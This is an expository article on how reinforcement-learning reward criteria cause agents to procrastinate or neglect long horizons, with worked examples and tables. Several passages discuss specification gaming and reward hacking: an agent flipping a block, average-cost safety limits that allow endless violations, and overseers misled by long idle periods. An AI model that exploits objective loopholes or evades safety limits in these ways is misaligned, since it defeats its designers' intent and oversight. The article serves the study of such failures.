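# Procrastination and Horizon Neglect: Failures Caused by the Reward Criterion in Reinforcement Learning

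## Reward functions, reward criteria and failures caused by the criterion

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act on its environment. A numerical score, called the reward, indicates success. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, while an agent running a factory might receive 1 for each unit produced.

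A reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour. To compare courses of action, the designer also needs a reward criterion, which combines the sequence of numbers into a single value for the agent to maximise, for instance their sum or average. Even with a reward function that nobody would want to correct, an agent can fail because of how the criterion treats time. In procrastination, the agent delays a valued act without bound, or for far longer than the designer intended, because the criterion does not penalise delay or even rewards it. In horizon neglect, the agent gives up large long-run value for small early gains because the criterion puts almost no weight on late steps.

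### States, actions and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state describes the system at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. For each state and action, the process specifies the probability of every possible next state. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that the present state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next one. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the example of an office robot that delivers mail. The state records where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and whether the robot is carrying any. The robot can move between five locations, pick mail up and hand it over. Mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot does. To encourage delivery, the paper assigns a reward of 10 to every state in which mail is neither waiting nor being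 carried, and 0 to all other states.

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action based on its state or history. Because outcomes usually depend on chance, a policy usually leads to a probability distribution over reward sequences, and its value is the expected value over that distribution. Most examples below are deterministic, so each policy yields one known sequence r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on.

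### Four criteria

The finite-horizon total is the sum of the rewards over a fixed number of steps, h:

r(0) + r(1) + … + r(h − 1)

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, call the finite-horizon model the easiest to think about and recommend it when the agent's lifetime is known, as with a hard deadline. Often the lifetime is unknown. The best policy may also change as the deadline nears. In basketball, for example, a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

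Letting the number of steps grow without limit gives the infinite total:

lim (n → ∞) of r(0) + r(1) + … + r(n − 1)

This sum may diverge. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 100 at every step, although the second is plainly better. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat the value as undefined when the total is infinite, so it can't be compared with other values. Total reward works as a criterion when the problem keeps the sum finite, for example when the agent is sure to reach a goal after which there are no more rewards or costs.

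Discounting keeps the sum finite in every case, provided the rewards are bounded. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it:

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + γ³·r(3) + …

Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ in three ways: as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick to bound the sum. The survival interpretation is exact if some outside cause stops the process with probability 1 − γ after each step, regardless of what the agent does. The expected undiscounted total reward up to the stop then equals the discounted value.

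Finally, limit-average reward is the long-run average reward per step:

lim inf (n → ∞) of [r(0) + r(1) + … + r(n − 1)] / n

Textbooks often write a plain limit here. The plain limit need not exist, as Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, shows with a sequence of ever longer runs: one step of reward 1, two steps of 0, four of 1, eight of 0, sixteen of 1, and so on, each run twice as long as the one before. The running average is 1/3 after three steps, 5/7 after seven, 1/3 again after fifteen and 21/31 after thirty-one. The lows stay at 1/3, the peaks settle towards 2/3, and the average never comes to rest. The lim inf deals with this by taking the pessimistic end of the swing. For each n, take the greatest lower bound on the running average from step n onwards, then let n grow. These bounds can only rise, and bounded rewards keep them from rising forever, so the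 lim inf always exists. In Hutter's sequence it is 1/3. (The lim sup, its optimistic counterpart, is 2/3.)

How much this matters depends on which policies are allowed. In a finite Markov decision process, the average reward always converges if the policy depends only on the current state. Swings like Hutter's require a policy that also depends on time or history. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) allows history-dependent policies only if their long-run frequencies of states and actions converge.

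*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) calls discounted and limit-average reward the two canonical criteria. Discounting is far more popular, but *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) describes average reward as often the more natural model for agents that run indefinitely.

### Effective horizon

A discounted sum runs over infinitely many steps, but most of its weight lies near the start. Hutter measures this with the effective horizon, the number of steps after which half of a criterion's total weight has gone. Under discounting, the share of the weight that lies beyond the first h steps is γ^h. Setting this equal to one half gives

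effective horizon = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

which is about 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9, 13.5 at γ = 0.95, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. A finite-horizon total weights its h steps equally, so its effective horizon is h/2. Limit-average reward has none, since it is prefix-independent: no finite number of early steps uses up any of its weight.

Discounting applies per step, so the effective horizon in seconds depends on the length of a step. Knox points out in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that autonomous driving software often uses steps of a tenth of a second. At that rate, a discount factor of 0.99, which seems to give distant rewards substantial weight, has an effective horizon of about seven seconds.

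### The same rewards, ranked both ways

Reward stream A gives 1 at each of the first ten steps and 0 forever after, while stream B gives 0 at each of the first ten steps and 1 forever after. A is like a factory that sells off its stock and closes, and B is like one that spends ten steps refitting and then produces indefinitely.

| Criterion | Stream A | Stream B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
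| Total over 10 steps | 10 | 0 | A |
| Total over 30 steps | 10 | 20 | B |
| Infinite total | 10 | diverges | no comparison |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 6.5 | 3.5 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 | 8.0 | 12.0 | B |
| Limit average | 0 | 1 | B |

The discounted values are sums of geometric series. At γ = 0.9, stream A is worth (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.5, and stream B is worth 0.9¹⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.5. The limit averages are 0 for A and 1 for B, because the average reward over n steps is 10/n for A and (n − 10)/n for B.

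The rewards are the same in every row of the table, and only their weighting over time changes. Stream A collects all the weight on the first ten steps and stream B collects the rest, so A scores higher exactly when more than half of the weight falls within the first ten steps, which means the effective horizon is shorter than ten. The preference switches from A to B at h = 20 for the finite-horizon total and at γ ≈ 0.933 for discounting. Both values give an effective horizon of ten steps.

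In another example, from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent makes a single choice among three actions, and a different action is optimal under each criterion. With a horizon of five steps, the actions are worth 6, 0 and 0. Discounted at γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5. The third action has the highest long-run average reward, at 11 per step. Knox gives a smaller example, a state with two loops leading out of it and back. One loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The first loop is optimal when γ is below 0.5, and the second when γ is above 0.5.

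Which ranking is correct depends on what the discount represents. If the factory faces a one-in-ten chance of being shut down after every step, A yields 6.5 expected units and B yields 3.5, and closing down is the sensible choice. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish this case, where the discount reflects a fact about the environment, from one where it is artificial and serves only to make the sums finite or the algorithm work. Artificial discounting deserves suspicion. Fixed discounting has worked well in games and similar tasks with well-defined objectives, but Pitis observes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody has shown that it is suitable for general use, for example as a model of human preferences.

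### A test for failures caused by the criterion

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. The standard examples concern the reward function. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

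Formal work on the problem tends to locate the gap between the true reward the designer has in mind and the proxy used to train the agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the ordering that the true reward induces. Skalse and colleagues, whose definition is reported in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one strictly higher and the true reward ranks it strictly lower. Streams A and B are such a pair, except that the proxy and the true reward are the same function. A designer who cares about the long-run average but trains at γ = 0.9 gets the wrong ranking even though the reward is perfectly accurate.

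This suggests a test for an unwanted policy that is optimal under the stated objective. If the policy stops being optimal when only the criterion is changed and the reward function stays the same, the failure is criterion-induced.

The test needs a restriction, because nearly any policy stops being optimal under some perverse criterion, such as one that minimises total reward, so almost anything would pass. Under the replacement criterion, more reward should never be worse, and a designer should be able to defend the criterion as a reading of the task. The criteria in the table meet both conditions. Suppose the factory's owner wants the refit, but the agent, trained at γ = 0.9, sells off the stock. Raising γ to 0.95 makes the sell-off no longer optimal, while the reward of 1 per unit stays the same and needs no correction.

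When the reward function itself is wrong, changing the criterion may not fix the failure. Knox's slides compare two drives. In one, the car makes progress for four steps, at a reward of 1 each, and then crashes at a penalty of 1, for a total of 3. In the other, it stays parked and earns 0. The running total of the crash is positive at every horizon, and its discounted value, 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ − γ⁴, is positive for every γ. If nothing more happens after the crash, both drives have a limit average of 0, so that criterion ranks them equally. No criterion on the list ranks the parked car above the crash, as any passenger would, so the reward has to change, most obviously through a larger penalty. This error is common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Of the nine that allowed this comparison, seven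 favoured a crash halfway to the destination over not setting out.

In a learning failure, the objective is sound, but the agent has not found, or has not kept to, a policy that scores well under it. At γ = 0.99, stream B is worth about 90 and stream A less than 10, so an agent that still takes A is not maximising its objective, and changing the objective would not address the fault. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent, once deployed, pursues a goal at odds with the one its training objective encoded, is also a learning failure. If the intended policy has a higher value than the actual policy under the stated objective, the failure is one of learning.

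Programmers often train an agent with a lower discount factor than the problem's own, which blurs this last distinction. Knox separates the problem's discount factor, which determines which policies are best, from the one a programmer sets in the learning algorithm. The algorithm's discount factor is never the higher of the two, and in deep reinforcement learning it is usually 0.99 or less, because a lower value makes learning more stable. Tessler and Mannor (2020) make the same observation in *Reward Tweaking* and note that the programmer has in effect changed the problem. Say that a team scores its agent by the total over 1,000 steps but trains it at γ = 0.9, and the agent takes A. The algorithm did what it was built to do with that discount factor, even though A looks like a failure of learning on the team's own measure, where B wins by 990 to 10. It seems best to run the test on the criterion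 that the algorithm maximises, which makes this failure criterion-induced, whatever the team's official objective.

### Is the line between function and criterion only a convention?

One objection is that the test rests on an arbitrary way of dividing up the objective. If we define a new, time-dependent reward by multiplying the old reward at step t by γ^t, the undiscounted sum of the new rewards equals the discounted sum of the old ones for every policy. So the agent that sells off the factory's stock can be described equally well as having the right reward and the wrong criterion, or the right criterion (a simple sum) and the wrong reward. Hutter's treatment gives the objection some support because it represents both finite horizons and discounting as sequences of weights on rewards. The convention in Boutilier and colleagues also gives it some support, because it allows rewards to depend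 on the time step but requires the rule that combines them to be the same at every step.

The objection is algebraically correct for finite horizons and discounting, but it does not extend to limit-average reward. Suppose that summing some time-dependent reward ranked streams in the same way as the limit average. A stream with a single 1 at step t and 0s elsewhere has a limit average of 0, the same as a stream of all 0s. The new reward would therefore have to give a 1 at step t the same value as a 0 at step t. Since this holds for every t, a stream of all 1s would have the same total as a stream of all 0s, although their limit averages are 1 and 0.

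One can still avoid this by letting the reward depend on the whole history. Let U(n) be the average of the first n rewards, with U(0) = 0, and let the new reward at step n be U(n) − U(n − 1). The new rewards sum to U(n) after n steps, so their infinite sum is the limit average (or, where no limit exists, the lim inf of their partial sums is the lim inf of the averages). But the state must now include a clock and a running average, and the reward for producing one unit shrinks towards zero as the run goes on, even though the unit is the same. One can call the result a reward function, but it no longer measures what the factory produces at each step. Boutilier and colleagues allow additions of this sort to the state, but say that they increase the number of states and make the model more ad hoc and cumbersome.

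This suggests a better reply, which also holds for discounting. The test only needs a division between reward and criterion that stays fixed during the test, even if it is not a natural one, and the designer has normally provided it. The owner wrote down "1 per unit". Folding the discount into the reward would make a unit produced at step 20 worth 0.12 of a unit produced now, which the owner never believed and would reject on reading it. Keeping the reward and the discount separate shows which of the designer's decisions to revisit, and the choice of discount is easily overlooked. Knox and colleagues list the discount factor, the termination conditions and the length of a time step among the things a full problem specification must include. Nine of the ten papers they studied most closely left out some details of the specification.

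The objection still holds in part, because a failure can be due to both the reward function and the criterion. This can happen with reward shaping, which adds hints to the reward to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a hint of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s) leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where s and s′ are the states before and after the step and φ can be any bounded function of the state. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on this result. The proof needs the γ in the hint to match the γ in the criterion. If they match, the discounted hints cancel in pairs and leave only −φ of the starting state, which is the same for all policies. If the hint was written for 0.99 and the agent trains at 0.9, the sum also includes 0.09 times a discounted sum of φ over the states visited, and the agent gains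 by lingering wherever φ is high. This failure counts as criterion-induced under the test, but it comes from a mismatch between the hint and the criterion, and a designer may reasonably fix it by changing either.

### Is it gaming if the agent does what it was told?

Another complaint is that the word "gaming" shifts the blame from the designer to the machine. An agent that takes stream A at γ = 0.9 is maximising the misspecified objective it was given, without finding a loophole or deceiving anyone.

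The complaint is right about the blame, and Krakovna and colleagues, who popularised the term "specification gaming", agree. They attribute these behaviours to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. For someone who is only developing algorithms, they consider specification gaming a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find unexpected ways to do what it was told, but it is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 such episodes from across machine learning, describes the result as getting what you asked for but not what you wanted.

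So "misspecified" and "gaming" are compatible descriptions, because misspecification is a property of the objective and gaming is the behaviour that results when an agent pursues that objective well. The definition refers to the stated objective, the score and the designer's intention, and does not require any cunning from the agent. Krakovna and colleagues name reward design, the training environment and auxiliary rewards as parts of the task specification, but not the discount, so it is unclear whether the definition covers the criterion as well as the reward function. However, they say that they use "task specification" broadly, for many aspects of how an agent is developed, and a discount factor that can reverse the ranking of two policies surely belongs among them.

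Flipping the block surprised people, whereas anyone could have predicted the choice of A with simple arithmetic. Those who prefer to reserve "gaming" for surprising cases can do so, because the test for a criterion-induced failure doesn't use the word. But they should keep a warning that comes with the concept. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have stayed closer to it. The same applies to a bad criterion. A factory agent too crude to discover the sell-off might keep producing, and its owner would learn what γ = 0.9 implies only after installing a better agent.

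## Why limit-average reward ignores any finite stretch of behaviour

Limit-average reward is prefix-independent, which means that the rewards in any finite prefix don't affect its value. A factory agent that maximises it would never sell off its stock and close, because its average would then fall to 0, but it could put off its ten-step refit for a thousand years and still be optimal.

### The proof

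If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and two reward sequences differ only in their first N steps, their totals after n steps differ by at most N, and their averages by at most N/n. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the two running averages have the same lim inf, and the same limit if one exists. For example, a million wasted steps change a billion-step average by at most 0.001 and a trillion-step average by at most 0.000001.

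The same bound applies when the agent delays by inserting N steps at the start. The first n steps of the delayed sequence gain N rewards at the front and lose N at the back, and the totals of these two groups again differ by at most N. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, call a criterion "shift-invariant" if putting a finite piece in front of a sequence never changes its value. They note that limit-average reward has this property and that reachability, the requirement to visit some target at least once, does not. An added piece can change whether reachability is satisfied because it may contain the only visit to the target.

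Limit-average reward ignores a finite stretch of behaviour however large the rewards in it are, as long as they are finite. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) gives an example, adapted from earlier work, in which the agent makes a single choice at the first step. One action leads to the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ... and the other to c, 2, 0, 2, 0, .... Both streams have a limit average of 1, because the first reward in the second stream adds only c/n to an n-step average, and c/n goes to 0 as n grows. Both actions are therefore optimal, whether c is a million or minus a million. Jonsson calls this the standard criticism of average reward, and Kaelbling and colleagues make it too.

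Limit-average reward meets the requirement in the test for criterion-induced failures that more reward never be worse. But it violates a slightly stronger requirement, which Jonsson takes as an axiom: if one reward stream is at least as good as another at every step, and better at some step, it should rank strictly higher.

### What the agent may do first

Prefix-independence is a property of reward sequences, but the behaviour it permits also depends on the environment, because the first N steps determine which state the agent is in afterwards.

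Let g*(s) be the best limit-average reward the agent can obtain from state s. Suppose the agent does anything for N steps and then follows an optimal policy. The rewards from the first N steps don't affect the limit average, so the value of this behaviour is the expected value of g* at the state the agent reaches after N steps. In a finite Markov decision process, an agent can therefore do anything for N steps and still be optimal, provided that it can still reach the best long-run behaviour afterwards, and does.

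We can check the proviso one action at a time. No action can raise the expected value of g*, since g* of the present state already reflects everything reachable from it. An action can only preserve it or lower it. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, call actions that lower it "gain-dropping", gain being another name for limit-average reward. The loss from the first N steps is the expected sum of the drops. Since no drop is negative, the loss is zero only if the agent has no chance of taking a gain-dropping action. Closing the factory is gain-dropping because it lowers g* from 1 to 0. An action with a one-in-a-hundred chance of wrecking the factory for good has a drop of 0.01, which later actions cannot recover.

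Limit-average reward does count irreversible losses, however early they come. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the examples of a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb again and one that damages its own parts on a risky route. In a communicating environment, by contrast, the agent can get from any state to any other and so can correct any mistake. They argue that essentially any real system with effectively irrevocable decisions falls outside the communicating case. This substantially restricts the claim that limit-average reward ignores any finite stretch of behaviour, since much of what an agent might do in its first million steps would break something.

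But the restriction protects less than it seems to, because the criterion depends on the best average still available, not on reversibility as such. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, calls an environment recoverable if g* is the same in every state. All communicating environments are recoverable, but so are some that allow irreversible changes. Dai's example of a harmless irreversible change is stirring cream into coffee, but others do harm. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, the agent can stay where it is, at a reward of 0 forever, or move permanently to another state, at a reward of −1 for the move and 0 from then on. Both choices have an average of 0, so both are optimal, although moving only loses reward and can never be undone. Likewise, a household robot that smashes an heirloom, at a penalty of 1,000, and then works as well as before has the same limit-average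 reward as if it had never smashed it.

The claim is strongest in recoverable environments, where no action is gain-dropping, so the agent can begin in any way. Zurek and Chen point out that even in these environments a policy can take arbitrarily long to settle into its long-run behaviour.

### The idling agent

The simplest such delay needs only two states. In the idle state the reward is 0, and at each step the agent leaves with probability ε for a working state that pays 1 forever. The expected delay is 1/ε steps. If ε is above 0, the agent is certain to leave eventually, and the limit average is then exactly 1. If ε is 0, it never leaves, and the limit average is 0. The expected average over the first n steps is

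1 − (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/(εn)

which gives the following values:

| Chance of leaving per step, ε | Expected delay in steps | Average over 1,000 steps | Average over a billion steps | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | a million | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | a trillion | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 0 | never leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

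The agent in the fourth row is optimal under limit-average reward, even though at ten steps a second it idles for more than 3,000 years on average. This is the milder sort of procrastination, in which the criterion fails to penalise delay but does not reward it. It is also criterion-induced, because with the same reward function, only the agent that leaves at once is optimal under discounting or under total reward over 1,000 steps.

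A policy that depends only on the current state cannot "idle for a million steps, then work", because doing so requires keeping track of time. In a finite Markov decision process, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal. In the idle state, such a policy must either leave at once or stay forever, and staying forever scores 0. A designer who allows only these policies would therefore seem to be safe from procrastination.

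The table answers the objection for policies that involve chance. None of the agents in it has a clock, and their delays have no upper bound. (With a clock, an agent can do even worse. Suppose it leaves with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The chance that it is still idle after t steps is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero, so its limit average is 1. Its expected delay is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.)

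Ruling out chance as well removes the delay from the two-state example, but in larger examples a policy can still waste time or reward by taking a bad route. Yu and Heidt describe three states in a ring, with an exit from the first to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. An agent that starts in the second state can reach the exit by continuing round the ring, for a reward of 2, or by jumping straight back to the first state, for a penalty of K. Both routes lead to an average of 1, for any K. The basic version of Yu and Heidt's algorithm takes the jump, because it first decides which exit to use and then looks for the quickest way there. They address this with a further algorithm that aims at near-optimal bias, a stricter criterion that breaks ties by early reward.

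Learning does not reliably remove the delay either. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its value as the action probabilities change. Here the value is 1 for every ε above 0, so the slope is zero and the algorithm does not move ε from a millionth towards a half. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, prove that the average reward varies continuously with the action probabilities, except possibly where one of them reaches zero. They also note that neural-network policies with the usual softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, never give an action zero probability. Such a policy therefore stays in the region where the value is the same however long the delay.

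Lee and Ryu's algorithm searches only among policies that give every action at least some fixed positive probability. In the two-state example, a minimum of 0.01 caps the expected delay at 100 steps. The minimum helps much less when leaving takes several correct moves in a row. If the agent needs five, makes each with probability 0.01 and starts again after any mistake, the expected delay is about ten billion steps.

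In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the average from finite runs, and delay lowers that estimate. An agent trained on runs of 1,000 steps would get an average reward of 0.99 in the first row of the table and 0.37 in the second, so it would probably learn to leave sooner. But it would do so only because the runs are finite, and it would in effect be maximising a finite-horizon total.

Early performance in a finite run does not determine the long-run average. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) gives an example in which the environment moves randomly between two states, regardless of what the agent does. One policy earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other policy earns the reverse. Suppose the process starts in the first state, leaves it with probability 0.0001 per step and returns with probability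 0.00005. The first policy has a limit average of 1/3 and the second of 2/3, yet the first is ahead in expected total reward for about 26,000 steps. Lower transition probabilities can make this misleading period arbitrarily long. So an overseer who watches an idle agent for a million steps may be unable to tell whether ε is tiny or zero, and one who watches a busy agent may prefer the wrong policy.

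Idling lowers the limit average once it carries a risk of permanent loss. Suppose each idle step has a 0.001 chance of causing a breakdown that leaves the agent at 0 forever. The limit average is now the probability of leaving before the breakdown, which is ε/(ε + 0.001·(1 − ε)). That is 0.99 at ε = 0.1, about 0.5 at ε = 0.001 and about 0.001 at ε = 10⁻⁶, and only an agent that leaves at once gets 1. Even a small risk restores the incentive to act, but only because staying idle is now a gain-dropping action.

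### Violations that never stop

Limit-average reward can be unaffected not only by a finite stretch of waste but also by events that recur forever, provided that they become rare enough. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at every other step. By step 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, it has been penalised 21 times, for an average reward of about −0.00002 per step. By step 2ᵏ the average is −(k + 1)/2ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. The limit average is therefore 0, the same as for an agent that is never penalised.

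This goes beyond prefix-independence, since no finite prefix contains all the penalties. Their average still goes to zero as long as the number of penalties in the first n steps, divided by n, goes to zero. Doubling the gap each time is more than enough. Penalties at every perfect square (steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) also average zero in the limit, although there are 1,024 of them by step 2²⁰.

The objection about clocks is stronger here. In a finite environment, an agent whose policy depends only on the current state, or on that state and a fixed, finite memory, will either eventually stop incurring penalties or incur them at a steady positive rate, because any state it visits infinitely often takes up a positive share of its time. To space penalties ever further apart, the agent has to keep a count that grows without limit. Dantam and Mayr treat the doubling sequence as a pathological case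 that forces optimal strategies for a certain combined objective to have infinite memory.

However, an agent that is still learning can produce the pattern without any such design, because its policy changes over time. A standard way to explore is to try random actions less and less often. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it makes about 14 exploratory moves in its first million steps and never stops making them, though the fraction of steps it spends exploring goes to zero. If some of these moves are dangerous, the danger recurs forever without lowering the limit-average reward.

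### Safety limits written as average costs

Designers often state a safety requirement as a limit on a cost. Each violation has a cost of 1, and the agent must maximise its reward while keeping the long-run average cost at or below some number d. (If the average does not converge, the pessimistic choice is its lim sup.) The points above also apply to this average. Whatever the value of d, the agent may commit a violation at each of its first million steps, and it need not stay below the limit later to compensate. Even a limit of zero allows violations at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

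Dai's thesis gives an example with robots that sometimes need a human operator to restore them, for instance by replacing a worn part or clearing the workspace. Dai assigns each reset a reward of −1 and takes the long-run average. A robot that calls the operator ten thousand times while learning, then stops calling, gets the same score as one that never calls. In the experiments, Dai plots the cumulative number of resets alongside the running average, and the cumulative curves level off. The height at which a curve levels off is the total number of resets, which matters to whoever employs the operator but does not affect the limit average.

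A cap on average cost can also miss long stretches of violations if it applies to the expected average over many runs rather than to the average within each run. Lee and Ryu, for example, define limit-average reward by taking the expectation first and then the lim inf. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Venel and Ziliotto, 2015) takes the lim inf within each run and then the expectation, and gives an example that shows why the order matters. In terms of costs, the example has an agent make a fresh random choice at steps 1, 3, 15, 255, 65,535 and so on. With probability 0.01 it commits a violation at every step until the next choice, and otherwise it commits none. The chance of a violation at any given step is 0.01, so the expected average cost is 0.01 over a run of any length and satisfies a cap of 0.02. But within a single run,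 the agent is certain to choose violations infinitely often. Each block is so much longer than everything before it that by the end of a block of violations, the run's average cost is close to 1. A cap on the lim sup of the average cost within each run would rule this agent out.

An average cost is reasonable for harms that the designer can accept at a steady rate, such as wear, fuel use or minor delays. It is a poor way to express "never" or "hardly ever". If the designer must use an average, one option is to make the violation irreversible in the model. The first violation permanently switches on a flag in the state, and every later step costs 1. A run's average cost is then 1 if it contains any violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected average cost equals the probability that the agent ever commits a violation. A limit of 0.01 now allows at most a 1% chance of any violation, and the agent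 with the doubling gaps fails it. The drawback is that further violations add nothing to the cost, so an agent that has committed one has no reason to avoid another.

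## Postponing forever when no moment to act is best

The idling agent gained nothing by waiting, but limit-average reward did not penalise its delay. In other problems, each further step of delay improves the outcome, so an agent that compares acting now with acting one step later always prefers to wait and never acts.

Hutter uses a small example to illustrate the motto that immortal agents are lazy. At each step the agent either waits, which gives no reward, or acts. The first time it acts, at step k, it receives a reward of (k − 1)/k, and it can earn nothing after that. The reward is 0.5 for acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. An agent that lives for m steps does best to wait until step m to act. The longer its lifetime, the later it acts, and in the limit it always waits and earns 0, although it could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

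The gain is tiny compared with the delay. Waiting one more step at step k raises the reward by 1/(k(k + 1)), which is about a millionth at step 1,000. An agent with a lifetime of a million steps spends 999,900 of them raising its reward from 0.99 to 0.999999.

### The limit of the best policies is not a best policy

The best policy for lifetime m waits at step 500 whenever m is above 500. The same holds for any other step, so as m grows, these policies converge to one that waits at every step. Their values converge to 1, but the policy they converge to has value 0, so a limit of optimal policies can be among the worst policies.

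By contrast, a policy that is optimal in the limit would maximise the infinite total, and no such policy exists here. Acting at step k + 1 beats acting at step k, and acting at any step after the first beats never acting. The values get arbitrarily close to 1, their supremum (the smallest number that none of them exceeds), but no policy attains it.

No moment to act is best when the reward for acting keeps rising with delay but an agent that delays forever gets less. An infinite future alone does not cause this problem, because if the rewards approached 1 and never acting also gave 1, never acting would be optimal. The problem can also arise without any delay, as when an agent may name any positive whole number n for a reward of 1 − 1/n. Both cases require an infinite set of options, since a finite set always has a best member.

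When no policy is best, a common way of choosing actions can make the agent wait forever. Many algorithms give each state a value, the most the agent can still get from there, and pick the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and next state's value. Until the lazy agent acts, that value is 1 at every step. Acting gives a reward of (k − 1)/k, while waiting gives 0 and leads to another state worth 1, so the agent waits. Each comparison is correct, because after one more wait the agent can still get more than (k − 1)/k, but the whole sequence of choices is a mistake because the agent never collects any reward.

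The usual consistency check doesn't reveal the problem either. The Bellman equation requires the value of a state to equal the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. This holds whether the waiting states all have a value of 1 or all have a value of 5. An agent that started with an estimate of 5 would keep waiting, and nothing in its experience would ever lower the estimate.

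The test for criterion-induced failures concerns an unwanted optimal policy, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to the infinite total, under which no policy is optimal. It does apply to limit-average reward, which ignores any single reward, so never acting ties with every other policy and is optimal. The test extends naturally to the infinite total if it also counts cases where the criterion leaves the agent without an optimal policy and a different criterion, with the same reward function, provides one.

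### What discounting repairs

The standard remedy, as Hutter notes, is to discount. Acting at step k is then worth γ^(k − 1)·(k − 1)/k. Waiting from step k to step k + 1 raises the prize but multiplies it by γ, so it pays only if

γ·k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k

Multiplying both sides by k(k + 1) gives γk² > k² − 1, or

k² < 1/(1 − γ)

The agent waits as long as this holds and then acts.

| Discount factor γ | Waiting pays while k² is below | Best step to act | Prize at that step | Effective horizon in steps |
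|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 (tied) | 0.90 or 0.91 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.97 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 or 101 (tied) | 0.99 | 6,931 |

Discounting removes the drop because the discounted prize shrinks towards 0 as k grows, and never acting also yields 0. More generally, when rewards are bounded, discounting makes the effect on the value of everything after the first N steps shrink to zero as N grows. If the agent also has finitely many actions at each step, an optimal policy exists. The Bellman equation now also rules out a value of 5 for every waiting state, because 5 is not equal to 0.9 times 5.

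The remedy depends on keeping γ away from 1. The best step is roughly 1/√(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the policies again converge to one that waits forever. Hutter warns that the limit policy for γ → 1 can perform very poorly, just like the limit policy for ever longer lifetimes, and that we may have to fix γ in advance without knowing how to choose it. The designer has exchanged an arbitrary lifetime for an arbitrary discount factor. (An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and replans at every step may postpone for a different reason, to which the next section turns.)

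Discounting also fails if the prize keeps growing by a factor of more than 1/γ per step, because waiting then always increases its discounted value. The agent eventually takes a prize worth k at step k, even though the prize has no upper bound, because its growth factor (k + 1)/k falls towards 1. At γ = 0.9 the agent takes it at step 9 or 10, and at γ = 0.99 at step 99 or 100. But if the prize grows by 20% per step, each wait at γ = 0.9 multiplies its discounted value by 1.08, and the agent never takes it. Lowering γ to 0.8 turns the factor into 0.96, so the agent takes the prize at once, but every fixed γ fails at some growth rate, and 0.8 fails at 30% per step.

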